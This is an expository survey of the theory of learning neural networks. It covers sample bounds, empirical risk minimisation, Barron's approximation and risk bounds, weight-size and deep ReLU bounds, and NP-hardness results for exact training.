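# The gap between the data and the computing time needed to learn neural networks

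## What a learner needs: data and computing time

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Learning a network means choosing these numbers from examples so that the function also predicts well on new inputs. The number of examples and the computing time limit every learning method. Statistical theory shows that the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, but many of the proofs rely on a method that compares every network in a set far too large to search in practice. Researchers have spent almost four decades studying whether faster methods can do as well with the same data, or with more.

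Statisticians such as Vladimir Vapnik first studied how much data a learner needs, but did not account for running time. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, credits a 1984 paper by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant with the idea that a theory of learning must treat data and running time together. In Valiant's model, a learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it outputs a predictor whose error is at most ε. This is called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The δ allows for an unlucky draw of examples, and the ε allows for rare inputs that the examples miss.

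### Risk and its two parts

An example is a pair (x, y). The input x is a list of d numbers drawn from some distribution, and the label y is the value to predict. In the standard set-up, the labels come from a target network with one hidden layer. Each of its k neurons takes a weighted sum of the d inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, max(0, t). The network's output is a weighted sum of the k results. The learner receives n independent examples and does not know the target's weights. In Valiant's original model, it also does not know the input distribution and must succeed for every possible one. Many later theorems require success only on one convenient distribution, often the Gaussian.

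The *risk* of a predictor h is its expected error on a fresh example from the same distribution. For numerical labels this is usually the squared error, R(h) = E[(h(x) − y)²]. For yes-or-no labels it is the probability of a wrong answer. Suppose the learner picks a predictor ĥ from a class H, say all networks with k hidden neurons. Its risk then splits in two:

R(ĥ) = min R(h) + [R(ĥ) − min R(h)], where both minima run over h in H.

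The first term is the *approximation error*, the risk of the best network in the class. It is zero if the target belongs to H and the labels contain no noise. The bracket is the *estimation error*, the extra risk from having only n examples to find that network. A larger class lowers the first term and tends to raise the second, and Barron's risk bound from the early 1990s gives a way to balance them. When the target may lie outside H, the learner can only aim for the best risk in the class plus ε. This is *agnostic learning*, and it is much harder computationally. Servedio finds only a few polynomial-time algorithms that achieve it for arbitrary input distributions, all for fairly simple classes.

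### Empirical risk minimisation

The risk depends on the unknown distribution, so a learner cannot compute it. The learner can compute the empirical risk, which is the average error on the n examples. *Empirical risk minimisation* means choosing the member of H with the smallest empirical risk. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes classical theory as the study of how large the sample must be for this choice to come close to the best predictor in the class.

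For a finite class and noiseless yes-or-no labels the answer takes a few lines. Call a member of H bad if its error exceeds ε. A bad member labels one random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all n examples with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most |H| bad members, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is below |H|e^(−εn). This is no more than δ once

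n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With that many examples, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every member of H that fits them all has error at most ε. The formula depends on neither the input distribution nor how the learner found its answer.

A network with d = 100 inputs and k = 10 hidden neurons, whose output is only the sign of its final sum, has 1,000 input weights, ten thresholds and ten output weights, or 1,020 parameters in all. At 16 bits per parameter, describing the network takes 16,320 bits, so the class has 2^16,320 members, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 11,312. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound gives about 113,000 examples, which is a small dataset by current standards.

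Exhaustive search for a network that fits the examples would take far too long, because the number of candidates has 4,913 digits. A machine that had tested 10^18 of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36. Reordering the ten hidden neurons leaves the function unchanged, but accounting for this symmetry reduces the number of candidates by a factor of only 3.6 million. The data requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, while the time for exhaustive search grows with the number itself, so one more bit of precision per parameter adds about 7,000 examples to the bound but multiplies the number of candidates to search by 2^1,020.

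Noise changes these figures but not the conclusion. If no member of H fits perfectly, the empirical risk of every member must lie within ε/2 of its true risk. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average strays from its expected value, then gives n ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε², or about 2.3 million examples for the same network. Classes with real-valued weights are infinite, so the VC dimension, a measure of a class's richness, replaces ln|H|.

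### How the class is searched

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps is at most a fixed power of the quantities that describe the problem, here d, k, 1/ε and 1/δ. A polynomial-time learner needs only polynomially many examples, since reading each one takes at least one step. A polynomial-time algorithm can still be impractical. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that one well-studied polynomial-time method would need about a petabyte of memory for a problem with 100 variables.

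Still, learning from a huge class can be fast if an algorithm can find a rule that fits the sample without checking the candidates one by one. A conjunction is a rule such as "x₁ is true and x₄ is false". An algorithm can learn one by starting with all 2d possible conditions and removing every condition that a positive example violates. The conjunction of the remaining conditions fits the whole sample. A parity function outputs whether a hidden subset of the inputs contains an odd number of ones. Each example gives a linear equation in the unknown bits that specify the subset, and Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear systems, finds a solution.

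| Class, with d = 100 | Members | Examples that suffice (ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05) | Finding a member that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | 3^100 | about 1,130 | Fast, by striking out conditions |
| Parity functions | 2^100 | about 720 | Fast, by Gaussian elimination |
| Pseudorandom functions | 2^100 | about 720 | No polynomial-time method, if one-way functions exist |
| Sign-output networks, k = 10, 16-bit weights | 2^16,320 | about 113,000 | No polynomial-time method known in general |

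Pseudorandom functions, which come from cryptography, are easy to compute from a secret key of d bits, but no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish one with a random key from a truly random function. They exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. The table's second and third rows have identical sample bounds but very different running times. The size of a class therefore sets an upper bound on the data needed but does not determine the computing time.

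### Proper and improper learners

Besides choosing how to search, a learner may be free to output a predictor outside the target class. A *proper* learner must output a member of the class, so if it is learning ten-neuron networks, it must return a ten-neuron network. An *improper* learner may output any predictor that is quick to evaluate. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, note that without this speed requirement, a learner could move all its computation into the predictor. The predictor could store the raw examples and search the class whenever a new input arrives, so everything would count as efficiently learnable.

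Improper learning can turn a hard problem into an easy one. For rules made of three conjunctions joined by "or", finding one that fits given examples is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a fast algorithm can check. But any such rule can also be written as clauses joined by "and", where each clause is an "or" of at most three conditions. There are at most (2d)³ possible clauses. A learner can treat each clause as a new input variable and remove those that any positive example violates. This gives a good predictor in polynomial time, though usually one outside the original class.

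Learning with the larger class of clause-based rules takes more data. With d = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the finite-class bound gives about 3,300 examples for the three-conjunction rules and about 55 million for the clause-based rules. In other cases, letting the learner choose from a larger class takes little extra data. Blanc and colleagues, citing work by Leonard Pitt and Valiant, note that a single neuron with a sign output and every weight restricted to 0 or 1 is hard to learn properly. The problem becomes easy if the learner can return arbitrary real weights.

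A proof that fitting is hard therefore does not apply to improper learners. Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2013) explain in *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity* that a learner may find a predictor outside H that makes no mistakes on the sample even when no member of H can do so. Its success would then not show whether a member of H fits the sample, which is the problem that is NP-hard. This is a serious limitation for neural networks, because people often train a larger network than the task needs.

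### Gaps and intractable classes

As far as we know, the three-conjunction rules illustrate a *computational-statistical gap*. A few thousand examples are enough to determine a good predictor, but the known fast method needs millions. Maleki and colleagues map such a gap into three regions. In the impossible region, there is too little data for any algorithm to succeed. In the hard region, there is enough data, but no known polynomial-time algorithm can exploit it. In the easy region, fast algorithms succeed. Someone in the hard region can get out of it by collecting more data.

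An *intractable class* has no such remedy, because under a stated assumption no polynomial-time learner succeeds on it from any polynomial number of examples. Pseudorandom functions are the clearest case. If a fast learner could predict them well, it could also distinguish them from truly random functions, which their definition rules out. The test would be to train the learner on an unknown function and check its predictions on fresh inputs. Accurate predictions would mean that the function is almost certainly pseudorandom, since nobody can predict the unseen values of a truly random one. The argument holds for any polynomial number of examples.

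The two claims also require different proofs. Blanc and colleagues observe that proving intractability requires only a lower bound on running time. Proving a gap requires a lower bound at small sample sizes and an algorithm at larger ones, so a gap can occur only in problems that are already fairly easy.

Small networks with one hidden layer are computationally intractable to learn if the input distribution may be arbitrary. Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014), in *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks*, stress that this holds for improper learners and for data that such a network generated exactly. They also note that people routinely train networks successfully. Both can be true because a hardness theorem about a class of networks requires only that some networks in the class be hard to learn. Daniely and Vardi (2020), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with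 Natural Weights*, describe the subsequent search for properties of the weights that would make learning efficient. Other researchers made assumptions about the inputs instead.

### What counts as evidence of hardness

An unconditional proof that no fast learner exists is out of reach for now. If P equalled NP, so that every problem with quickly checkable solutions were also quickly solvable, then empirical risk minimisation would run in polynomial time for practically every class of interest. Any proof to the contrary would settle the P versus NP question on the way. Theorists work with weaker kinds of evidence:

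- NP-hardness of fitting the examples rules out polynomial-time proper learners, unless randomised polynomial-time algorithms can solve every problem in NP.
- Cryptographic and other average-case assumptions rule out improper learners too, because a good predictor would break a cipher or solve random puzzles that specialists believe to be hard.
- Lower bounds for a restricted family, such as *statistical query* learners, which see only noisy averages over the data, need no unproved assumption and apply to that family alone.
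- The failure of the best known algorithm marks where present methods stop and proves nothing about methods that nobody has found.

Most work on improper learning relies on cryptographic assumptions because NP-hardness concerns the worst possible input, whereas a learner faces random examples. Blanc and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao. It shows that using certain standard techniques to prove improper learning intractable from NP-hardness would imply a collapse in the hierarchy of complexity classes, which few theorists expect.

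Lower bounds for restricted families of algorithms can also make a problem look harder than it is. No statistical query algorithm learns parity functions efficiently, but Gaussian elimination does. Maleki and colleagues give the statistical example of recovering a simple signal from noisy copies of a symmetric four-way array with side length d. Statistical query algorithms that make polynomially many queries need about d³ copies, while a fast method based on eigenvalues or singular values succeeds with about d². When a family excludes such ordinary methods, a lower bound for that family is only weak evidence that the problem itself is hard.

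The assumptions behind hardness results can also turn out to be false. The 2013 work by Daniely and colleagues relied on a strong new conjecture about random constraint problems, which Sarah Allen, Ryan O'Donnell and David Witmer soon refuted. But Servedio credits the 2013 technique with many of the best current hardness results, which now rest on safer assumptions.

A far more established assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), was refuted in October 2026. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of conditions on N true-or-false variables, each condition involving three of them. ETH is the assumption that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially in N. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it with a subexponential algorithm that an AI model discovered, and OpenAI published its own refutation. This has had no practical effect so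 far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory. But theorems that assumed ETH now rest on a false premise, including the sharpest trade-off of Blanc and colleagues, in which a constant factor more data cuts the running time from exponential to linear.

Their weaker version still stands, since it assumes only that randomised polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve all of NP. It gives a class that can be learned in linear time from a number of examples proportional to d, but takes more than polynomial time to learn from only about log d examples. A subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT can still be far slower than polynomial, so P ≠ NP remains open and widely believed. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reported lowering his confidence in it from 97%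 to 95% after the refutation of ETH. By late November, after AI systems had proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, he had raised it to 96%.

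## Risk bounds without a usable algorithm, 1993 to 2020

The finite-class bound does not establish whether a class contains a good network, and someone with a real data set seldom knows how many neurons the function behind it requires. In the early 1990s the statistician Andrew Barron showed how many neurons are enough for networks with one hidden layer to approximate a particular class of smooth functions. For many of these functions, the number of neurons and the number of examples can both be modest even with a hundred inputs. But the proofs rely on networks that nobody knew how to find quickly.

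### The Barron norm

Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, measures a function by how much it oscillates. The starting point is the Fourier formula, which builds f out of waves:

f(x) = ∫ e^(iω·x) f̂(ω) dω.

The vector ω is the frequency of one wave. Its direction is the one along which the wave varies, and its length |ω| sets how fast. The magnitude |f̂(ω)| is the strength of that wave in f. The Barron norm multiplies the two and adds up the result over all frequencies:

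C_f = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω.

A finite norm implies bounded first derivatives, but the converse is false. The norm of a function that varies along only one direction does not depend on d. The bell curve exp(−|x|²/2) has a norm of at most √d. For most other functions that depend only on the distance from the origin, Barron expects the norm to grow exponentially with d, which would make the theory's guarantees weak.

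The approximation theorem concerns sigmoidal neurons, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the weighted sum of the inputs grows. If the inputs lie in a ball of radius r, then for every k there is a network f_k with k such neurons that satisfies

E[(f(x) − f_k(x))²] ≤ (2rC_f)²/k.

This holds for every distribution of inputs on the ball. The dimension enters only through C_f and r.

Some recent papers use "Barron space" for a different class, the functions that an infinitely wide network with suitably bounded weights can compute. In *Neural network approximation and estimation of classifiers with classification boundary*, Caragea, Petersen and Voigtlaender (2022) proved that the two classes differ, because a finite C_f does not guarantee that such a network with ReLU activations can compute f. That guarantee requires a stronger condition, with at least |ω|² in place of |ω| for high frequencies.

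### The sampling proof

Barron's proof turns f into an average of neurons and then samples from it.

1. Subtract the constant f(0) and keep the real part of the Fourier formula. If θ(ω) is the phase of the wave with frequency ω, then f(x) − f(0) = ∫ [cos(ω·x + θ(ω)) − cos θ(ω)] |f̂(ω)| dω.
2. Multiply and divide the integrand by |ω|/C_f. The function p(ω) = |ω||f̂(ω)|/C_f integrates to one, so it is a probability density. The right-hand side is now the average, over frequencies drawn from p, of the functions g_ω(x) = (C_f/|ω|)[cos(ω·x + θ(ω)) − cos θ(ω)]. A cosine changes by no more than its argument does, so |g_ω(x)| is at most rC_f.
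3. Replace the waves by neurons. Each g_ω varies along one direction only, so a staircase of step functions can follow it as closely as desired. The heights of the steps add up to at most 2rC_f, and a steep sigmoid is almost a step. Up to an arbitrarily small error, f − f(0) is therefore an average of single neurons, each with an output weight of at most 2rC_f.
4. Draw k neurons independently from the distribution behind this average, and let the network output their mean plus f(0). At each x the expected output is f(x), and the variance is at most (2rC_f)²/k. Averaging over x gives the same bound on the expected squared error.
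5. At least one possible draw does no worse than the expectation. That draw is the network in the theorem.

The rate does not depend on the dimension because the fourth step uses the variance of a mean of k independent draws, which falls as 1/k however many coordinates each draw has.

The argument shows that a good network exists but doesn't give a way to build it, because the density p depends on f̂, the Fourier transform of the unknown function f. Drawing the neurons requires knowing which frequencies are strong in f, and the learner has only n labelled points. If the input distribution is known, the learner can estimate the strength of any single frequency by averaging over the data. But the number of distinct waves with the same |ω| is exponential in d, so checking them one by one takes exponential time. Tensor methods later recovered the neurons' directions from data under additional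 assumptions about the target and the inputs.

With the neurons fixed in advance, fitting only the output weights is a quick least-squares problem and avoids the search. Barron proved that this approach fails in the worst case. For any k functions chosen before seeing f, some f with a bounded norm has a squared approximation error of at least order k^(−2/d). With d = 100, halving this lower bound takes 2^50, or about 10^15, times as many functions. With adjustable neurons, doubling k halves the upper bound on the error. The advantage over fixed functions therefore comes entirely from fitting the neurons to the target, the part of training with no known fast method.

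### The 1994 risk bound

Barron (1994), in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, added the cost of estimating the network from data. The inputs now lie in the cube [−1, 1]^d, the labels lie in a known interval, and |ω| in the norm becomes the sum of the absolute values of ω's coordinates. A network with k neurons has k(d + 2) + 1 parameters. Barron restricts each to a grid of values fine enough to leave the approximation error at the same order. The class is now finite, and the logarithm of its size is of order kd log n. Dividing by n gives the estimation error, as in the finite-class bound, and the risk satisfies

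E[(f̂(x) − f(x))²] ≤ constant × [C_f²/k + (kd/n) log n],

where f̂ here denotes the estimated network. For noisy labels, the Hoeffding argument gave an error that shrinks only as 1/√n. Barron's analysis uses special properties of the squared error to get 1/n in the second term.

The sum of the two terms is smallest when they are equal, at k = C_f √(n/(d log n)). The risk is then of order C_f √(d log n / n).

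The table gives the values for d = 100 and C_f = 1, with natural logarithms and all constants set to one. The last column is n^(−2/(d+2)), the best possible rate when the only assumption is that f has bounded first derivatives.

| Examples n | Neurons k | Parameters | Barron's bound | Generic rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 3 | 307 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| 10^6 | 27 | 2,755 | 0.07 | 0.76 |
| 10^8 | 233 | 23,767 | 0.009 | 0.70 |

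To bring the generic rate down to the 0.07 that Barron's bound reaches with a million examples would take about 4 × 10^57 examples.

The comparison somewhat overstates the networks' advantage, because a finite Barron norm is a much stronger assumption than bounded first derivatives. The generic rate for functions with s bounded derivatives is n^(−2s/(2s+d)), which matches n^(−1/2) only at s = d/2, or 50 derivatives here. The bound also depends on the choice C_f = 1. With C_f = 10 and a million examples, it rises to 0.74. Johannes Schmidt-Hieber pointed out in later work on deep networks that a Fourier series estimator can reach the same rate, so the gain is not specific to neural networks.

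### Where the theorem needs the minimiser

Barron's 1994 theorem applies to the estimator f̂, defined as the network on the grid with the smallest sum of squared errors on the n examples. The theorem therefore assumes exact empirical risk minimisation. The proof compares f̂ with the good network from the sampling argument, rounded to the grid. Because f̂ is the minimiser, it fits the examples at least as well as that network does. The learner does not have to find the sampled network itself, since any network on the grid that fits as well would suffice.

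Exhaustive search is the obvious way to guarantee such a fit. The paper's counting formula allows about 10^6,780 networks for the million-example row of the table, with labels in [0, 1], a grid spacing of 1/√k and the ramp-shaped neuron from Barron's example. A second theorem covers the case where C_f is unknown. Its estimator minimises the squared error plus a complexity penalty over all network sizes and weights, so it too is a global minimiser. Barron reports in a closing remark that Daniel McCaffrey and Ronald Gallant had removed the grid. Their extension applies to the least-squares minimiser over a continuous range of weights, which is no easier to compute in general.

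Barron noted in the 1993 paper that no known algorithm provably produces accurate estimates for this class in time polynomial in the number of variables. Later statistical work often still assumed exact minimisation of the training error. Caragea and colleagues, for instance, study classifiers whose boundary between two classes is locally a function with a finite Barron norm. For uniformly distributed inputs, they prove a risk bound of order n^(−1/4), up to logarithms and a factor polynomial in d. Their estimator exactly minimises the number of training mistakes over ReLU networks with three hidden layers.

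### Adding one neuron at a time

The search becomes smaller if the learner chooses the neurons in sequence. Lee Jones had proved that such a greedy procedure works for a general class of approximation problems, and Barron refined the result and applied it to networks. Suppose f(0) = 0 for simplicity. Given the current network f_(k−1), the next one is

f_k = (1 − a) f_(k−1) + a g,

where g is a single new neuron with an output weight of at most b = 2rC_f in size, and a is its share. The earlier neurons keep their input weights. The learner chooses a and g to make the squared error as small as possible.

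The proof that the greedy network achieves the same bound as the sampled one reuses the sampling idea. Write e_k for the root-mean-square error after k neurons. If g were drawn at random from the distribution in the sampling proof, its average would be f. The cross term in the expanded square would then average to zero, and the expected squared error would be at most (1 − a)² e_(k−1)² + a²b². Some neuron does at least as well as this average, so the best one does too. Now take a = 1/k and suppose that e_(k−1)² is at most b²/(k − 1). Then e_k² is at most b²(k − 1)/k² + b²/k² = b²/k, and the bound follows by induction. The choice at each step need only bring the error within order 1/k² of the best possible.

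In the example with 27 neurons, the greedy method replaces one search over 2,755 parameters with 27 smaller searches, each involving one neuron's 100 input weights and threshold. The same grid still offers about 10^250 choices for each neuron. The squared error is not a convex function of these weights, so a method that only moves downhill can stop at a local minimum far from the best neuron. Barron described the error surface at each step as "still multimodal". Another version, which looks for the neuron that correlates best with the current residual, f − f_(k−1), has the same difficulty. No single neuron fits the residual exactly, so every step is an agnostic learning problem for one neuron.

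If the dimension d is small and fixed, searching a grid at each step takes polynomial time. Lee, Bartlett and Williamson (1996), in *Efficient agnostic learning of neural networks with bounded fan-in*, obtained an efficient learner by limiting how many inputs each hidden neuron reads. With that limit, each neuron has only a fixed number of weights to search, even if the network has many inputs. Barron's class has no such limit, so the exponent in the running time of a grid search grows with d.

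The greedy method also led to a risk bound that allows inexact training. Cheang and Barron (2001), in *Penalized least squares, model selection, convex hull classes and neural nets*, study networks of step-function neurons whose output weights have absolute values summing to at most c. They compare the training error of the k-neuron estimate with the smallest training error that any weighted combination of such neurons can reach, however many it uses. If the excess is at most 4c²/k, the risk is of order √(d log n / n), the same rate as with exact training. The greedy method meets this condition if it solves each single-neuron search well enough. The learner still needs a guarantee that its training error is close to the global optimum.

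### Bounds by weight size

The estimation error in the bounds so far grows with the number of neurons. Counting parameters could not explain why neural networks in the 1990s often predicted well with many more weights than training examples. Bartlett's *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important* (1996) replaced the number of weights in the bound with their size. *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks* (1998) is the full journal version.

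Bartlett considers labels of +1 or −1 and a network with a real-valued output whose sign is the prediction. Fix a margin γ. A training example counts as a failure if the output has the wrong sign or is smaller than γ in absolute value. With high probability, every network in the class has a probability of error of at most the share of training failures plus a complexity term. For one hidden layer, with inputs between −1 and 1 and the absolute weights into each neuron summing to at most A, the complexity term is of order

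A³ √(log d / n) / γ²,

up to further logarithms. The number of neurons k does not appear. The proof uses the same sampling lemma as Barron's. Any network with small output weights, however wide, is close to an average of a few of its neurons, so it is enough to count small networks.

The bound now depends strongly on the size of the weights. With d = 100, n = 10^6, γ = 1 and constants set to one, the term is about 0.02 for A = 2 but above 2 for A = 10, which makes the bound useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

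Bartlett's theorem holds for all networks in the class at once, so it applies to any training algorithm. After training, a user can measure the weights and the training failures and compute a bound. This is an advantage over a theorem about an estimator that nobody can compute. But the bound is small only if training has found a network with small weights and few failures, and the theorem does not guarantee that an efficient algorithm will find one. Bartlett took the result as support for weight decay and early stopping, two common ways to keep weights small during training, but he did not show that they reach a low training error.

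### Deep ReLU networks and the error actually reached

Schmidt-Hieber (2020), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, extended the statistical theory to deep networks and made the training error an explicit part of the bound. The target is a composition of several functions, f = g_q ∘ … ∘ g_0. Each component of g_i depends on at most t_i variables and has smoothness β_i, which is roughly the number of bounded derivatives. Later functions in the chain can make the result rougher, so the effective smoothness β_i* is β_i multiplied by min(β_j, 1) for every later function g_j. The rate is set by the hardest link in the chain:

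φ_n = max over i of n^(−2β_i*/(2β_i* + t_i)).

The input dimension d appears in the exponent only if some component depends on all d variables and is not smooth enough to compensate. For a sum of d functions of one variable, each with smoothness 1, φ_n is n^(−2/3). Schmidt-Hieber also proved that no estimator can improve on φ_n by more than a constant factor over the whole class when the intermediate functions do not depend on more variables than earlier stages supply.

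For networks of the best depth, which grows as log n, the upper bound on the risk has an extra factor of order log³ n. In the additive example with a million observations, n^(−2/3) is 0.0001 but log³ n is about 2,600, so the bound is 0.26 with constants set to one. Schmidt-Hieber thinks the extra factor is probably an artefact of the proof. Schmidt-Hieber and Vu later amended the condition on the depth in *Correction to "Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function"*.

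The networks in this theory are sparse. All weights lie between −1 and 1, and only about nφ_n log n of them may differ from zero. An exact minimiser must therefore choose which connections to keep as well as their weights. Instead of assuming that training succeeds at this, Schmidt-Hieber defines Δ_n as the expected difference between the training error that a method reaches and the smallest training error in the class. For networks that satisfy the theorem's conditions, the risk R of the method then obeys

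Δ_n/4 − C′φ_n L log² n ≤ R ≤ 4 × (approximation error) + 4Δ_n + C′φ_n L log² n,

where L is the number of hidden layers, C′ is a constant and the approximation error is the largest squared difference between the target and the best network in the class. For the exact minimiser Δ_n is zero, which gives the rate above. If Δ_n is much larger than φ_n L log² n, the risk is of the same order as Δ_n. In this setting, a method that stops at a poor local minimum pays for it in prediction error, and more data help only if Δ_n falls too.

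The lower bound in this inequality applies only to proper learners, which here must output a network from the sparse class. So a large Δ_n for every fast method would not rule out a fast improper learner.

Schmidt-Hieber left open how large Δ_n is for stochastic gradient descent. One possible approach was to prove a heuristic from the physics of disordered magnets, which says that most local minima of a large network have a training error close to the global minimum. A proof would bound Δ_n for any method that reaches a local minimum.

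Later risk bounds often include a similar term. *Minimax Excess Risk of First-Order Methods for Statistical Learning with Data-Dependent Oracles* (2023) traces the trade-off between optimisation and generalisation to a 2007 paper by Léon Bottou and Olivier Bousquet. *Deep learning with missing data* (2025) bounds the excess risk of sparse deep networks by an optimisation error, an approximation error and an estimation error of order sL/n up to logarithms, where s is the number of non-zero weights. The bound no longer requires the inputs or weights to be bounded, but it takes the optimisation error as given.

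Other authors analyse gradient descent directly. *Stability & Generalisation of Gradient Descent for Shallow Neural Networks* (2021) covers wide networks with one hidden layer. Its bounds depend on the smallest value, over all weights W, of

(training error at W) + constant × ‖W − W₀‖²/(ηT),

where W₀ holds the starting weights, η is the step size and T is the number of steps. The expression is small if some network with a low training error lies close to the starting point compared with √(ηT). The running time needed therefore depends on how far away such a network is. In August 2026, *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* (2026) treated over-parametrised deep networks in a related way. Its optimisation lemma compares gradient descent with a set of reference weights. The lemma assumes that every step lowers the training objective sufficiently, and that a linear approximation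 around the current weights predicts the reference network's output up to an error proportional to the squared distance between the two sets of weights. This second condition says little unless the reference weights are close to those that gradient descent visits.

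## Worst-case hardness of fitting and predicting, 1988 to 2026

Barron's theorem and many later risk bounds apply to the network with the smallest training error. A few years before Barron's work, complexity theorists had begun to ask whether any fast algorithm could find that network. The simplest version of the task is to decide whether a network with given wiring has weights that reproduce every label in a list of examples. Stephen Judd proved in the late 1980s that this problem is NP-complete, meaning it is NP-hard but its solutions are quick to check. The wiring was part of the input, however, so small and regular networks might still have been easy to train.

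### Three threshold neurons

Blum and Rivest (1988) proved in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* that deciding whether a network can fit a given set of examples is NP-complete even for a network with d inputs, two hidden neurons and one output neuron. All three neurons are threshold neurons, which output 1 if the weighted sum of their inputs exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise.

The proof disguises a colouring puzzle as training data. The puzzle consists of d items and a list of groups of items. The task is to colour every item red or blue so that each group contains both colours, which is NP-hard once groups may have three members. The training inputs have one bit per item:

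- The input with only zeros has label 1.
- For each item, the input with a single 1 in that item's position has label 0.
- For each group, the input with 1s in the positions of its members has label 1.

Suppose the output neuron computes AND, so the network outputs 1 only if both hidden neurons do. A valid colouring then gives weights that fit. One hidden neuron, the "red" one, has weight −1 on every red item, weight d on every blue item and threshold −1/2. It outputs 1 on the zero input, 0 on each single red item, and 1 on every group, because each group has a blue member whose weight outweighs those of all the red members. The other hidden neuron, the "blue" one, follows the same rule with the colours swapped.

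Weights that fit the examples also give a valid colouring. An item is red if the red neuron outputs 0 on its single-item input, and blue otherwise. The zero input has label 1, so the red neuron's threshold is negative. Every red item has a weight at or below that threshold. In a group with only red members, the sum of these weights would also be at or below it, and the network would wrongly output 0. The same argument rules out groups with only blue members. Blum and Rivest add a few inputs and examples to force the output neuron to act as an AND.

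For example, take three items and the groups {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}. Two of the three items must share a colour, so no valid colouring exists, and no network with an AND output fits the seven examples. A network with an OR output could fit them if one hidden neuron outputs 1 when the inputs sum to less than 1/2 and the other outputs 1 when they sum to more than 3/2. The extra inputs and examples in the full proof exclude such solutions.

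### Exact training of ReLU networks

Threshold neurons jump from 0 to 1, whereas the neurons used in practice are usually continuous. DasGupta, Siegelmann and Sontag (1995), in *On the Complexity of Training Neural Networks with Continuous Activation Functions*, gave the first hardness proof for a three-neuron network with a continuous activation. *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) points out that some authors simply cited Blum and Rivest for the hardness of training ReLUs. It proved that minimising the squared error of a single ReLU is NP-hard, even to within an almost polynomial factor of the minimum. If a single ReLU fits the data perfectly, linear programming finds it, since each positive label gives a linear equation and each zero label a linear inequality. With two ReLUs, the problem is NP-hard even when a perfect fit exists.

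These proofs need many inputs. If d and k are both fixed, a 2018 algorithm by Raman Arora, Amitabh Basu, Poorya Mianjy and Anirbit Mukherjee finds the exact minimum for one hidden layer in time polynomial in n:

1. For each hidden neuron, guess which training inputs make it active, meaning that its weighted sum is positive. A hyperplane separates these inputs from the rest, so there are only about n^d possibilities instead of 2^n.
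2. Guess the sign of each output weight. Its size does not matter, because scaling the neuron's input weights and threshold has the same effect.
3. The network's output on every example is now linear in the remaining weights. Minimising the squared error is a convex quadratic problem, which standard methods solve in polynomial time.
4. Try all the guesses and keep the best result.

The running time is n^(O(dk)). With 1,000 examples, each neuron can split the data in just under a million ways if there are two inputs, and in about 10^140 ways if there are 100.

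*New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (Brand, Ganian and Rocton, 2026), the full version of a 2023 conference paper, extends the method to several hidden layers and several outputs. It requires a constant number of inputs and neurons, and each hidden neuron may feed only one other neuron. Deeper neurons receive a nonlinear function of the original input, but that function is linear among examples that activate the same earlier neurons, so the hyperplane count applies to each such group. The algorithm takes n^(O(d·w·2^w)) time, where w is the number of hidden and output neurons.

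Other constant-size networks can be made to fit this pattern by copying each hidden neuron once for each outgoing connection. The larger network has the same depth and can compute everything the original could, so its best training error is at least as low. But the weights that achieve this error may not correspond to any setting of the original weights. It remains open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can exactly train every constant-size network in its original form.

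Training remains hard when only d or only k is fixed. As Brand and colleagues recount, Vincent Froese and Christoph Hertrich proved that training is NP-hard even for two-dimensional inputs when the number of neurons may grow. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that finding the smallest number of hidden neurons is also NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers, even with one-dimensional inputs.

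For k = 1, Froese and colleagues showed in 2022 that, assuming ETH, the exponent of n must grow in proportion to d. Because this bound depends on ETH, it lost its support in October 2026. Their W[1]-hardness result rests on a weaker assumption and still rules out running times in which the exponent of n stays the same for every d.

Some of these problems may be harder than any problem in NP. The class ∃ℝ contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It includes all of NP and probably more. In 2022, Daniel Bertschinger and colleagues proved that training fully connected ReLU networks with two inputs and two outputs is among the hardest problems in this class. Training may fall outside NP because problems in NP must have short solutions that are quick to check, and the weights of a perfect fit may have no short exact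 description.

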